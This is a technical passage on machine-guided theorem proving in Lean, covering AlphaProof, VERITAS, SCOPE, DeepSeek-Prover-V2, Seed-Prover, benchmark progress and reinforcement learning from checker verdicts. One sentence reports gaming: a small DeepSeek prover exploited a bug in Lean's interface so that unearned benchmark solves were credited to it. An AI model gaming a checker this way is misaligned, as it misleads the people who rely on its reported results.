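A model can guide this loop in three places. The first is the choice of library facts, often called *premise selection*. Mathlib has far too many facts to show a model at every step. It contained 176,873 theorems and lemmas when Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) built the search system they describe in *VERITAS*. ReProver, a 2023 system, searches the library for facts that look relevant to the goal and gives them to the model that writes the tactic. It came with LeanDojo, a toolkit that extracts pairs of goals and tactics from Mathlib's proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) calls LeanDojo the default environment for machine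 learning with Lean.

The *policy*, the part that proposes and ranks tactics, is also trained on these pairs. Given a goal from a human proof, it learns to predict the tactic the human used. The third part, the *value estimate*, predicts how hard a goal will be to prove. It is also trained on known proofs. If a proof had three tactics left when a goal came up, it learns to predict three for that goal.

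All three parts make mistakes, and these mistakes slow the search. In the example, the estimate of 2 for the `cases'` branch was wrong, and the search tried eight tactics before this became clear. A mistake can also keep the search from finding a proof at all. If the policy had never proposed `induction'`, the search might have run until its time limit without proving a true theorem.

But none of these parts can mark a goal as proved. An estimate of zero remaining steps does not close a goal, and a badly chosen library fact still has its own checked proof. If the kernel is sound, it will not accept a proof of a false theorem, however badly the search is guided.

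### Hammers

Some goals need only a long mechanical search through known facts. A *hammer* is a tool that sends such goals to automatic provers outside the proof assistant. The best known is Sledgehammer, for Isabelle. It selects facts that look relevant, often several hundred, and translates them and the goal into a simpler logic that the provers can handle.

If an outside prover reports success, Sledgehammer uses its answer to rebuild the proof inside Isabelle. The most useful part of the answer is often the list of facts the proof needed. An outside prover might start with 500 facts and use four. A much weaker prover inside Isabelle can then often find a proof from those four, and the kernel checks each step. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) compares this with SMTCoq, a Coq tool that requires outside solvers to supply certificates, which Coq then checks.

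Rebuilding sometimes fails because the inside prover runs out of time or lacks a kind of reasoning that the outside prover used. It can also fail because the translation dropped a detail, in which case the outside proof may be wrong. The proof assistant can't distinguish these cases, so the goal stays open. In the design by Kommuru and colleagues, a goal likewise counts as failed if its certificate does not pass. The user can try another outside prover, or ask for the intermediate steps and prove each one separately.

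A proof assistant could instead accept the outside answer as an axiom. This would avoid rebuilding the proof, but it would add the outside prover and the translation to the trusted computing base.

### AlphaProof's search

GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI introduced in 2020, showed that a language model could write proofs that a checker accepts. A later version solved 36.6 percent of miniF2F, a collection of formal problems from school mathematics competitions. HyperTree Proof Search (2022) guided its search with a value estimate trained together with the tactic model (Vamshi and Yang, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, 2026), and reached 41.0 percent. Both systems now matter mainly as forerunners of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof.

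*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network reads a goal as Lean displays it, proposes six tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.

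When a tactic splits a goal into several, the estimate counts only the longest branch. If one subgoal needs five tactics and the other three, the count is five, although the proof will contain all eight. The researchers chose the longest branch rather than the total because it rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

The search repeatedly walks down the tree from the original goal. At each goal it follows the tactic with the highest score:

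score = Q + c × P × √(visits to the goal) / (visits to the tactic + 1)

Q is 0.99^(n − 1), where n is the estimated number of steps remaining, so it is 1 when one step remains and about 0.90 when 11 remain. The second term favours tactics that the search has rarely followed. In this term, c is a small number that grows slowly with the number of visits to the goal, and P depends on the probability the policy assigns to the tactic.

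Suppose the search has visited a goal 100 times, following tactic A 95 times and tactic B five times. The estimated proof length is 11 steps with A and 15 with B. Q is 0.904 for A and 0.869 for B. If P is close to 1 for both, the second term, with the published settings, adds about 0.003 for A and 0.053 for B. B's total is higher, so the search follows B next even though its estimated proof is longer.

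P is nearly always close to 1. Hubert and colleagues compute it by taking the 200th root of the policy's probability, so a tactic with a probability of 60 percent gets 0.997 and one with 1 percent gets 0.977. The policy therefore mainly affects which tactics enter the tree, and its ranking hardly affects which of those the search explores. The search adds six more tactics to a goal it visits often, but by the published formula this first happens after about 2,150 visits.

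Like the small search above, AlphaProof works on the hardest unproved subgoal first. It keeps one tree for the whole attempt and never commits to a step, because a prover can return to any earlier position, whereas a chess program must eventually make a move it cannot undo.

AlphaProof's search uses two private axioms that are not allowed in a finished proof. The first can prove anything, and the search uses it to temporarily close other subgoals while it works on one. The second turns a statement into its negation so that the search can look for a disproof. Combined with ordinary logic, it could also prove anything. Each finished proof or disproof therefore gets a separate final check. The standard Lean program processes a file with the full statement and proof, and a further command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

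### AlphaProof's training and results

DeepMind first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics from Mathlib. In the last and main stage, the network learned by trial and error.

This stage needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing several versions of each and about 80 million in all. Many were mistranslations, but a prover can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem because it is a definite statement. AlphaProof tried to disprove the statement in half of its attempts.

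A scheduler favoured problems that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, because AlphaProof had little to learn from those it always or never solved. Each problem started with a budget of 250 walks down the search tree, which rose by 17 percent for every recent failure, up to 16,000. Only successful proofs and disproofs went into the training data, and a tenth of every batch still came from Mathlib.

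The main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. Translating the problems took about 100,000 more. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30 percent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 walks per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search, so the training had improved the guidance itself.

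For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on the problem at hand. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then practises on them alongside the original until it finds a proof or uses up its budget. Hubert and colleagues measured what the extra effort bought:

| Computing per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems, without geometry | PutnamBench, test part |
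|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

PutnamBench consists of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Increasing the computing from two minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, adds about 11 percentage points on the two harder collections. Increasing it from 12 hours to 500 days, another factor of 1,000, adds about 15 more. Results also varied by subject. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 72.6 percent of the IMO algebra problems but only 20.3 percent of the combinatorics problems.

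At the 2024 IMO, experts wrote the formal statements by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini guessed 500 answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each one within ten minutes. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to one problem and 98 percent to another, but only 7 percent to the hardest. AlphaProof then solved three of the six problems, with two to three days of extra training for each. These included the hardest problem, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

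Other systems have since overtaken AlphaProof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the December 2025 Putnam competition, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. AxiomProver had solved eight when the competition ended and solved the other four over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

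By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, averaging about $74 and six hours per problem. AlphaProof's 56.1 percent came from a subset of 189 problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but Aleph's perfect score leaves little doubt that it is the stronger system.

Newer systems rely less on choosing one tactic at a time. Aleph's proofs contain about 18 lemmas on average, and many current models write long stretches of proof in one go. They also choose library facts differently. In ProofBench, a current test that Epoch AI tracks, the model can search Mathlib itself over up to 40 turns, and the final proof counts only if Lean's checker accepts it.

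### Using the error messages

When a tactic fails, AlphaProof discards it without using Lean's error message, which often explains what went wrong. Acharya and colleagues built VERITAS, which uses these messages throughout the search. It needs no special training and works with general-purpose language models.

VERITAS first asks the model for five complete proofs. If Lean rejects them all, the search begins with what they got right. The steps before the first error become a *verified partial proof*, and the goal that Lean displays at that point becomes a new goal in the tree. Several components then use Lean's output:

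- An automatic repair step replaces the failed tactic with a set of standard ones and checks the proof again.
- The Retriever looks for library facts that suit the goal. If Lean reports an unknown name, it also looks for real names that resemble it.
- The Tactician, a language model, sees the rejected attempts with their error messages and writes six new ways to finish the proof.
- The Critic, also a language model, estimates which goals are promising. It also reads the first five failures and gives theorems that look hopeless a smaller budget.

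A fourth role, the Strategist, follows fixed rules and suggests a general approach, such as induction, from the form of the goal.

One of the test problems asks for a proof that any number n above 10 that is both a square and a cube is at least 64. All five initial attempts assumed that n was below 64 and wrote it as x² and as t³. Lean accepted their proof that x is below 8, but the automatic tactic they used could not show that t is below 4. VERITAS kept the five steps before the error. Given the error message, the Tactician then supplied the missing argument that if t were at least 4, t³ would be at least 64. The proof passed Lean's check in the first round of the search.

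Acharya and colleagues tested VERITAS on the 244 test problems of miniF2F using two inexpensive models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They also rebuilt three earlier methods. The COPRA-style method asks for one tactic at a time and backtracks after failures. In the Reflexion-style method, the model summarises its failures before trying again. The DSP+-style method has the model sketch a proof for automatic tactics to complete, and doesn't show the model any errors. Every method started from the same five attempts per theorem.

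| Method | Solved with Haiku 5.5 | Solved with GPT-6 Luna | Cost of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attempts, no search | 71.7% | 61.1% | none |
| DSP+-style | 72.5% | 62.7% | $1.87 / $2.69 |
| Reflexion-style | 84.0% | 76.2% | $2.48 / $2.85 |
| COPRA-style | 85.7% | 79.1% | $2.32 / $3.47 |
| VERITAS | 86.9% | 82.8% | $0.77 / $1.36 |

The costs cover the whole test set, so VERITAS spent less than a cent per theorem. It solved only three more theorems than the COPRA-style method with Haiku, which could be chance, but it cost a third as much. AlphaProof had already solved nearly all of miniF2F, so these scores are notable for their low cost. VERITAS with Haiku also solved 17 of 55 harder combinatorics problems, while five attempts alone solved 10.

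The researchers then removed one component at a time. When limited to a single round, the search proved eight fewer theorems with Haiku and 13 fewer with Luna. Hiding the rejected attempts and their errors from the Tactician reduced the total by four with Haiku and five with Luna. Removing the Retriever reduced it by one with each model, perhaps because these models can already produce many of Mathlib's names without it. Of the theorems that the search added, 10 of 37 with Haiku and 17 of 53 with Luna needed no new model output. They came from repairing or completing the five original attempts, which a system that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would have discarded.

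The Critic's estimates were good. Across both models, the search proved 3 of the 52 theorems that the Critic rated below 10 percent and 60 of the 84 that it rated higher. But a wrong estimate can leave a true theorem unproved. Without the Critic, VERITAS solved one more theorem with Haiku and five more with Luna, though the search cost 41 and 26 percent more, respectively.

Vamshi and Yang, by contrast, did not show error messages to the model. Their search uses Lean only to count how many attempts succeed. With a specialised prover and 256 attempts per problem, it solved 87.1 percent of miniF2F. Prover Agent, which does show error messages to the model, solved 86.2 percent with the same prover and a similar budget, so a search can do well without them. But the two systems differ in many other ways. The VERITAS experiment is a better test of what the feedback adds because it hid only the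 failed attempts and their errors. It suggests a modest gain of about 2 percent of the theorems.

### Letting ordinary code write the proof

A model can choose sensible steps and still fail because it writes a wrong number. In *SCOPE*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied this failure by training a small language model of 135 million parameters on induction, inequality and divisibility problems. In the first experiment, the model wrote complete Lean proofs. It predicted 96 percent of the tokens correctly on held-out examples, yet Lean accepted none of its proofs for the 218 test problems.

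Much of a proof is routine syntax, so a high average can hide many wrong numbers. Zhou and Li counted the numbers separately on a control set of 20 problems. The model got each number right about 79 percent of the time, and a proof contained about 15 of them (14.9 on average). If the errors are independent and every number matters, the chance that a whole proof is right is

0.79^14.9 ≈ 0.03.

This predicts fewer than one success in 20, and the model had one. A single success is weak evidence for the formula, so Zhou and Li also tested the idea without a model. They replaced numbers at random in correct proofs and had Lean check the results. The formula predicted that 53.0 percent would pass, and 55.8 percent did. The small excess came from numbers that do not always matter, such as a positive multiplier in front of a square.

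The 3 percent figure applies to the control set. In the main test, 181 of the 218 problems asked for a proof that an expression is a sum of squares plus a remainder. There the model got only 9 percent of the numbers right, which makes complete success almost impossible.

The model's plans were much better than its arithmetic. It had chosen exactly the right sequence of moves for 117 of the 218 problems. Zhou and Li therefore had the model choose only the moves, from a list of 194, and the values that go with them. An ordinary program carries out each move with exact arithmetic, and another turns the result into Lean code. Lean then checks the proof, so neither program has to be trusted.

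To prove that x² − 4x + 2w² − 4w + 10 is never negative, the model first splits off the square (x − 2)², and a program computes the remainder, 2w² − 4w + 6. The model then splits off 2(w − 1)², which leaves 4. The last move depends on what kind of number is left, and since 4 is not negative, the claim follows. A second program writes a line of Lean for each square and a final line that adds them up.

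With this division of labour, 117 of the 218 proofs passed. All 101 failed proofs first went wrong at the last move, and in 55 of them the model had given the wrong move a probability of at least 90 percent. The cause was a delay in the model's input, which still showed the remainder from one step earlier when the model chose the last move. In the example, it would show 2w² − 4w + 6 instead of 4. After Zhou and Li corrected the delay and retrained the model, 191 proofs passed. Training harder on the last move without correcting the delay had slightly reduced the number of passes, to 110, because the model still lacked the number it needed.

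DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an older prover about 50 times larger, solved 18 of the same problems. It had to write out its proofs without a program to do the arithmetic, and the test problems came from the same generators as SCOPE's training data, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model reasons better. A fairer test is Lean-Workbook, a public collection that Zhou and Li did not create. After they extended the list to 220 moves, the full system proved 60 percent of the 3,536 problems they could grade. Somebody has to write a program for every move, so the method works best where a few hundred moves cover most of the problems.

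## Using a model to propose lemmas, plans and complete proofs

Choosing one tactic at a time works badly for long proofs because the search has to get through hundreds of steps without a plan. Mathematicians usually start by guessing intermediate results, called *lemmas*, then prove each one and combine them. Many current provers do the same. A model writes an outline that states the lemmas but leaves their proofs open, and the system tries to prove each lemma separately. The checker then checks the combined proof. Axiom Math's solution to the first problem of the 2025 Putnam competition, for example, contains 23 theorems and is 652 lines long.

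Splitting a proof into lemmas can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas, and a model has a 30 percent chance of proving any one of them in a single attempt. If it has to prove all five in the same attempt, its chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent, so it needs about 400 attempts on average. If it can keep each lemma it proves, it needs only about 17 short attempts on average. This assumes the model has already found the right lemmas, which is often the hard part.

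### An outline with three lemmas

The squares of the odd numbers are 1, 9, 25, 49 and so on, and each leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. Every odd number has the form 2k + 1, so a model might propose this outline:

```lean
theorem odd_square (k : ℕ) : (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by
  have expand : (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) + 1 := by ring
  have h1 : k * (k + 1) % 4 = 0 := by sorry
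  have h2 : (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 % 2 = 1 := by sorry
  have h3 : k * (k + 1) % 2 = 0 := by sorry
  rw [expand]
  omega
```

The word `have` introduces an intermediate claim, and `%` gives the remainder of a division. The tactic `ring` proves the claim `expand` by ordinary algebra. The other three claims end in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The last two lines replace the square with its expanded form and call `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, to finish the proof from the claims above.

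Lean accepts the outline with a warning that it uses `sorry`. The theorem therefore follows from the three open claims, which still need proofs.

The claim `h1` is false. A program that tries small values of k soon reaches k = 1, where k(k + 1) is 2, which is not a multiple of 4. A short Lean proof turns this counterexample into a refutation that the kernel can check:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ k : ℕ, k * (k + 1) % 4 = 0 :=
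  fun h => absurd (h 1) (by decide)
```

The system deletes `h1` and runs the outline again. It still passes, because `omega` can use `h3` instead.

The claim `h2` is true, since the square of an odd number is odd. But the outline also passes without it, so the system can drop `h2` instead of proving it.

If the system deletes `h3` as well, `omega` fails, so this lemma is needed. It is true because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and Mathlib already contains that fact. The finished proof is:

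```lean
theorem odd_square (k : ℕ) : (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 % 8 = 1 := by
  have expand : (2 * k + 1) ^ 2 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) + 1 := by ring
  have h3 : k * (k + 1) % 2 = 0 :=
    Nat.even_iff.mp (Nat.even_mul_succ_self k)
  rw [expand]
  omega
```

Lean then has to check the whole proof, even if each piece has already passed on its own, because the proof of a lemma may have used an assumption that is not available at that point in the outline.

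An open placeholder must block acceptance, however small the gap looks. Suppose the system had left `h1` open and the theorem had said 16 instead of 8. The outline would still pass with the same warning, because the new claim follows from `h1`. But the new claim is false, since 3² leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 16. A system that ignored the warning would have accepted it as proved. The gap also appears in the list of the theorem's axioms.

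### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) used outlines of this kind to train a prover. DeepSeek-V3, their company's large general-purpose model, reasoned well about mathematics in ordinary language but struggled to write complete Lean proofs. The researchers therefore had it write only the outlines, and used a much smaller prover with 7 billion parameters to fill in the details.

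1. DeepSeek-V3 reads the formal statement, works out a proof in ordinary language, and writes a Lean outline in which each step is a `have` that ends in `sorry`.
2. Each open claim becomes a separate theorem, with the earlier claims as extra assumptions.
3. The small prover tries to prove each of these theorems.
4. If it succeeds with all of them, their proofs replace the placeholders and complete the proof of the original statement.
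5. The researchers join this proof to DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning to make a training example. They collected hundreds of these, all from problems that the small prover could not solve in one piece.
6. They train a model with 671 billion parameters on these examples and on other proofs, and then let it improve by trial and error, with Lean marking its attempts.

The extra assumptions in step 2 make each lemma easier to prove, but they can lead to wasted effort. In the odd-squares outline, `h3` follows at once from `h1`, because every multiple of 4 is even. The small prover could therefore prove `h3` from `h1`, and that proof would be useless if `h1` turned out to be false. This cannot lead to a false theorem, since nobody can fill the placeholder in a false `h1`.

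The finished model doesn't need the pipeline. It writes its reasoning, including a plan, and then a complete proof in a single answer. These answers average about 6,750 tokens on miniF2F. Early in the trial-and-error stage, its proofs often didn't follow its plans. Ren and colleagues added a penalty for leaving out planned lemmas, and report that this made the proofs more accurate, especially for complex theorems.

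The model's scores are now out of date. It solved 88.9 percent of miniF2F's test problems with 8,192 attempts at each, and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench with 1,024 attempts at each. The researchers also credited a 7-billion-parameter version with solving 13 more PutnamBench problems, but that count is unreliable because the smaller model had exploited a bug in Lean's interface.

### Keeping a store of proved lemmas

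In DeepSeek's pipeline, each lemma belongs to one outline. The system in *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed group, instead writes lemmas as separate theorems before the main one and stores the proved ones in a shared pool. Lean can check each lemma by itself, and later attempts can reuse a proved lemma even if the attempt that produced it failed.

For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts with conjectures instead of an outline. A model proposes about 5,000 of them. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for instance, one conjecture might be that the function is periodic, and another that it never takes the same value twice. The prover tries to prove or disprove each one. Those it proves go into a pool of facts and prompt new conjectures. After some days, the pool holds several thousand facts.

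Most of these facts are probably useless in the final proof, so the system ranks them. It removes lemmas that have very short proofs or that a language model rates as irrelevant, and gives the prover the top few hundred to use on the main theorem. Lemmas that the prover had rarely managed to prove often turned out to be crucial. This makes sense because the prover can prove an easy lemma again when it needs one. The same filter would discard `h3` from the odd-squares proof, with little loss.

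This method solved two of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and easier settings of Seed-Prover solved others. With a separate geometry program, the system proved five of the six.

*ProofCompass* (2025) uses a filter that needs less computation. A language model judges whether each proposed lemma is provable from the theorem's assumptions, then selects up to five that match the main steps of an ordinary-language proof. The model must leave out any lemma that merely restates an assumption or the conclusion. An outline with a lemma that restates the conclusion can pass Lean's check, but a single placeholder still stands in for the whole proof.

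ByteDance's next system, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), combines outlines with stored lemmas:

1. A model writes a proof in ordinary language.
2. Another model turns it into a Lean outline with open lemmas.
3. A prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma, with three attempts and up to three rounds of revision for each.
4. If it disproves a lemma, the outline goes back for revision. If it can do neither, the system treats the lemma as a new theorem and writes an outline for it.

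The process ends when the prover has proved every lemma or when the outlines are nested too deeply. Hilbert, an earlier system, also paired a general reasoning model with a specialised Lean prover. ByteDance added a model trained specifically to write outlines. During training, an outline earned a reward only if Lean accepted its structure, it contained at least three lemmas, none of them was judged false, and a language model rated the outline highly.

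The published results give a rough idea of how much the outlines help:

| Test | Prover alone | With outlines |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 660 problems | 54% | 88% |
| FATE-H, 100 graduate-level problems | 57% | 80% |
| FATE-X, 100 problems at PhD level | 10% | 33% |

The full system also gives each problem more attempts and uses another model, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the success rate more than tripled on the hardest problems, where a plan should matter most.

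### Writing a whole file and repairing it

A model can also write a complete file, run it through Lean, read the errors and try again. Claude Code wrote its 7,800-line compiler proof in Rocq this way. Seed-Prover's lightest setting works similarly, giving the model Lean's error messages and its own summary of earlier attempts. ByteDance's researchers saw the model correct only its Lean syntax in some revisions and change its plan, sometimes completely, in others.

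Repairing a whole file becomes less efficient as the file grows, because the model has to rewrite the correct parts each time and old versions fill up its *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can consider at once. Seed-Prover's middle setting therefore repairs difficult lemmas separately, and its finished proofs can exceed 1,000 lines. The prover in Seed-Prover 1.5 submits one lemma at a time and never has to rewrite a lemma that Lean has accepted. It can also search Mathlib and run small Python programs, for example to test a claim on specific numbers.

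General-purpose models can now do much of this without special training. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) built LEAP, which has such models plan in ordinary language, split a problem into smaller units and repeatedly refine the Lean proofs.

Models that work this way can also fail by never submitting a proof. In ProofBench, a proof counts only if the model submits it within 40 turns. Vals AI's *proof bench* reports that many models use up their turns without submitting, even though the test displays a turn counter, gives increasingly strong warnings over the last ten turns, and allows only submission on the final turn.

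### Many short attempts or fewer long ones

Someone with a fixed budget can spend it on many fresh attempts or on repairing a few. If each fresh attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02, a single attempt will probably fail, but the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48 for 32 attempts and about 0.87 for 100. The attempts can run at the same time, and a checker automatically identifies any success, so a weak prover can achieve a lot through repeated attempts.

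Real results fall well short of what this formula predicts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 61.9 percent of miniF2F's 244 test problems with one attempt each, 82.4 percent with 32 attempts, and 88.9 percent with 8,192. If every attempt at every problem had a 61.9 percent chance of success, 32 attempts per problem would almost certainly solve them all.

The main reason is that 61.9 percent is an average. The model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Fresh attempts at any one problem may well be independent, but nobody knows p, the chance that each will succeed, in advance, and every failure is evidence that it is low. After 8,192 attempts at each problem, 27 remained unsolved. If p were one in 1,000 for one of these, 8,192 attempts would have had a 99.97 percent chance of solving it. For most of them p must be much lower, and it is zero if the formal statement is false.

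Repeating a more elaborate search has the same limitation. Acharya and colleagues ran VERITAS three times on 69 theorems that Claude Haiku 5.5 had failed to prove in five attempts. It proved a little over half of them in each run. VERITAS proved 34 theorems in all three runs and 27 in none, leaving only eight with mixed results. If every theorem had had the same chance of being proved in every run, about 51 would have had mixed results.

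Repair can help when fresh attempts keep failing in the same way, because the error message gives the model information it lacked. Seed-Prover proved problem 2 of the 2022 Olympiad in its lightest setting, which generates between 64 and 256 proofs, counting revisions. Without revisions, it needed 8,192 proofs. VERITAS shows a similar benefit with a current model, GPT-6 Luna, which gained more from the search with Lean's feedback than from going from one attempt to five.

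But repairs take longer because they have to run one after another, and a model can use them all on a bad plan. Seed-Prover guards against this by making 8 to 16 fresh starts and revising each up to 8 to 16 times. This seems a sensible default when nobody knows whether a problem needs a better plan or only a few corrections.

### What a rejected lemma can teach

A counterexample is the most useful result of a failed lemma, because it proves the lemma false and may suggest a replacement. In the odd-squares example, k = 1 makes k(k + 1) equal to 2, which is even but not a multiple of 4. This suggests `h3`, the weaker claim that the proof needs.

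Sometimes the counterexample is an isolated special case, which suggests a *missing hypothesis*. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The harmless-looking lemma

```lean
n - 1 + 1 = n
```

is therefore false for n = 0 and true for every other natural number. Adding the assumption that n is positive makes the lemma provable, but the outline must then show that n is positive wherever it uses the lemma. If it can't, the plan had a real gap. Lean similarly defines division by zero to give zero. Mathematicians call such conventions *junk values*, and the language model that rated outlines for Seed-Prover 1.5 had instructions to look for mistakes involving them.

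An attempt to prove a lemma may also fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematical idea, such as the prover running out of time or making an incidental mistake. In one VERITAS run, Lean rejected a proof of Fermat's little theorem, a standard fact about prime numbers, because the model had cited a library lemma that does not exist. The proof passed after the system suggested a real one. Discarding a lemma after such a failure would be a mistake, so Seed-Prover 1.5 is right to split an unproved lemma further and to send the outline back only when it has disproved the lemma.

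When training its outline writer, ByteDance used a language model's assessments that lemmas were false because these were easier to obtain than formal disproofs. The assessments can be wrong, but the kernel still rejects any attempted proof of a false lemma.

### Provers in late 2026

Scores on PutnamBench went from 7 percent to 100 percent in about 16 months:

| System | Date | Problems solved |
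|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 49 of 658 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 331 of 660 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 88% of 660 |
| Aleph | December 2025 | 637 of 672 |
| Aleph | August 2026 | 672 of 672 |

The systems used very different amounts of computing power, so the table shows what was possible at each date but can't be used to compare their efficiency. ProofBench no longer separates the best models either. Its 100 private problems are at advanced-undergraduate or graduate level, and by late October 2026 four models had reached 100 percent on Vals AI's ranking.

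A harder test is lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, hosted by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean. It collects difficult theorems whose Lean statements need little more than Mathlib's existing definitions. Most already have a published proof in ordinary language, so the main task is to formalize a known argument. The organiser usually left out problems that Harmonic's Aristotle could solve from a single request, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage in the ranking. Anyone can submit a solution, but according to lean-eval's *Lean Eval* documentation, it counts only if an automatic judge called Comparator accepts it.

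In lean-eval's ranking, Seed Prover led on 1 June 2026 with 45 problems solved. By 23 November, the ranking listed 264 for Axiom Prover and 262 for a team called Humanfia. The organisers add new problems over time, so better provers do not explain the whole increase. But the solved problems include research mathematics such as the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved in 2025. The conjecture is that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction of space must be three-dimensional.

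Humanfia's notes describe a large-scale version of the outline method. Its agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, split a statement into smaller claims, freeze the wording of each, and prove them in parallel, splitting claims again where necessary. One result is a formal proof of a 2013 theorem by John Pardon about the symmetries of three-dimensional spaces. The proof consists of 5,271 Lean files, excluding the libraries it builds on, and the complete check took 2 hours and 47 minutes on a computer with four processors.

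Models wrote all of that proof, but people built the software that coordinates the agents, prepared a starting package and chose which existing Lean projects the agents could use. For the Kakeya problem, the package contained notes on the proof route, the relevant papers and a few Lean lemmas. Such help makes scores hard to compare, so *Live lean triathlon*, another benchmark, tests provers with different amounts of guidance: a bare statement, an outline with open lemmas, or a plan in ordinary language.

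Provers have also produced new results. Lean FRO's *About* page lists Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which autonomously solved nine problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection in May 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, which improves on the previous bound. This result also has a Lean formalisation.

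## Training a model on the checker's verdicts

Many of the provers described so far learned from the checker's verdicts. The method is *reinforcement learning*: a model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For formal proofs the checker can supply the scores, so nobody has to mark millions of attempts by hand. A typical training run repeats these steps:

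1. The model writes several proofs of the same formal statement.
2. Lean checks each one, usually within a time limit.
3. Each accepted proof earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
4. The training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the accepted proofs and less likely to write the others.
5. The loop moves on to another statement.

A popular method for step 4, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same statement. It computes a number called the *advantage*:

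advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose Lean accepts two of eight attempts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected proof has an advantage of −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in a proof according to that proof's advantage. A limit on each update keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much.

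If Lean accepts all eight attempts at a statement or none, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained only on statements that their model had proved between one and four times in eight tries. This left 3,800 statements when they started from Kimina-Prover and 1,700 when they started from the stronger DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B.

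Ji and colleagues also let the model read Lean's error messages and revise its proof within the same answer. With 32 attempts per problem, this raised Kimina-Prover's score on miniF2F from 63.1 to 68.4 percent, compared with 65.5 percent after training without the messages. DeepSeek's model gained only one point on miniF2F, from 75.6 to 76.6 percent, and fell from 49.0 to 47.8 percent on ProverBench, a mix of competition and textbook problems. Ji and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a shortage of suitable statements, since a prover trained this way needs harder problems as it improves.

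The time limit also affects what the model learns, because a correct proof that takes too long earns no reward. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) compared limits from 5 to 30 seconds. Five seconds gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs ran out of time. Fifteen seconds worked best overall, sometimes better than 30, perhaps because it encouraged the model to write shorter proofs.

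### Credit for each tactic

A pass-or-fail reward treats all rejected proofs alike. If a proof fails at the last of 30 tactics, training discourages the 29 good ones as much as the bad one. Lean reports where the errors are, and Kim and Yun used these reports to score each tactic separately.

In an accepted proof, every tactic scores 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. Later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on a failed step. No tactic in a rejected proof has a positive score, so a model can't earn credit by adding harmless steps that prove nothing.

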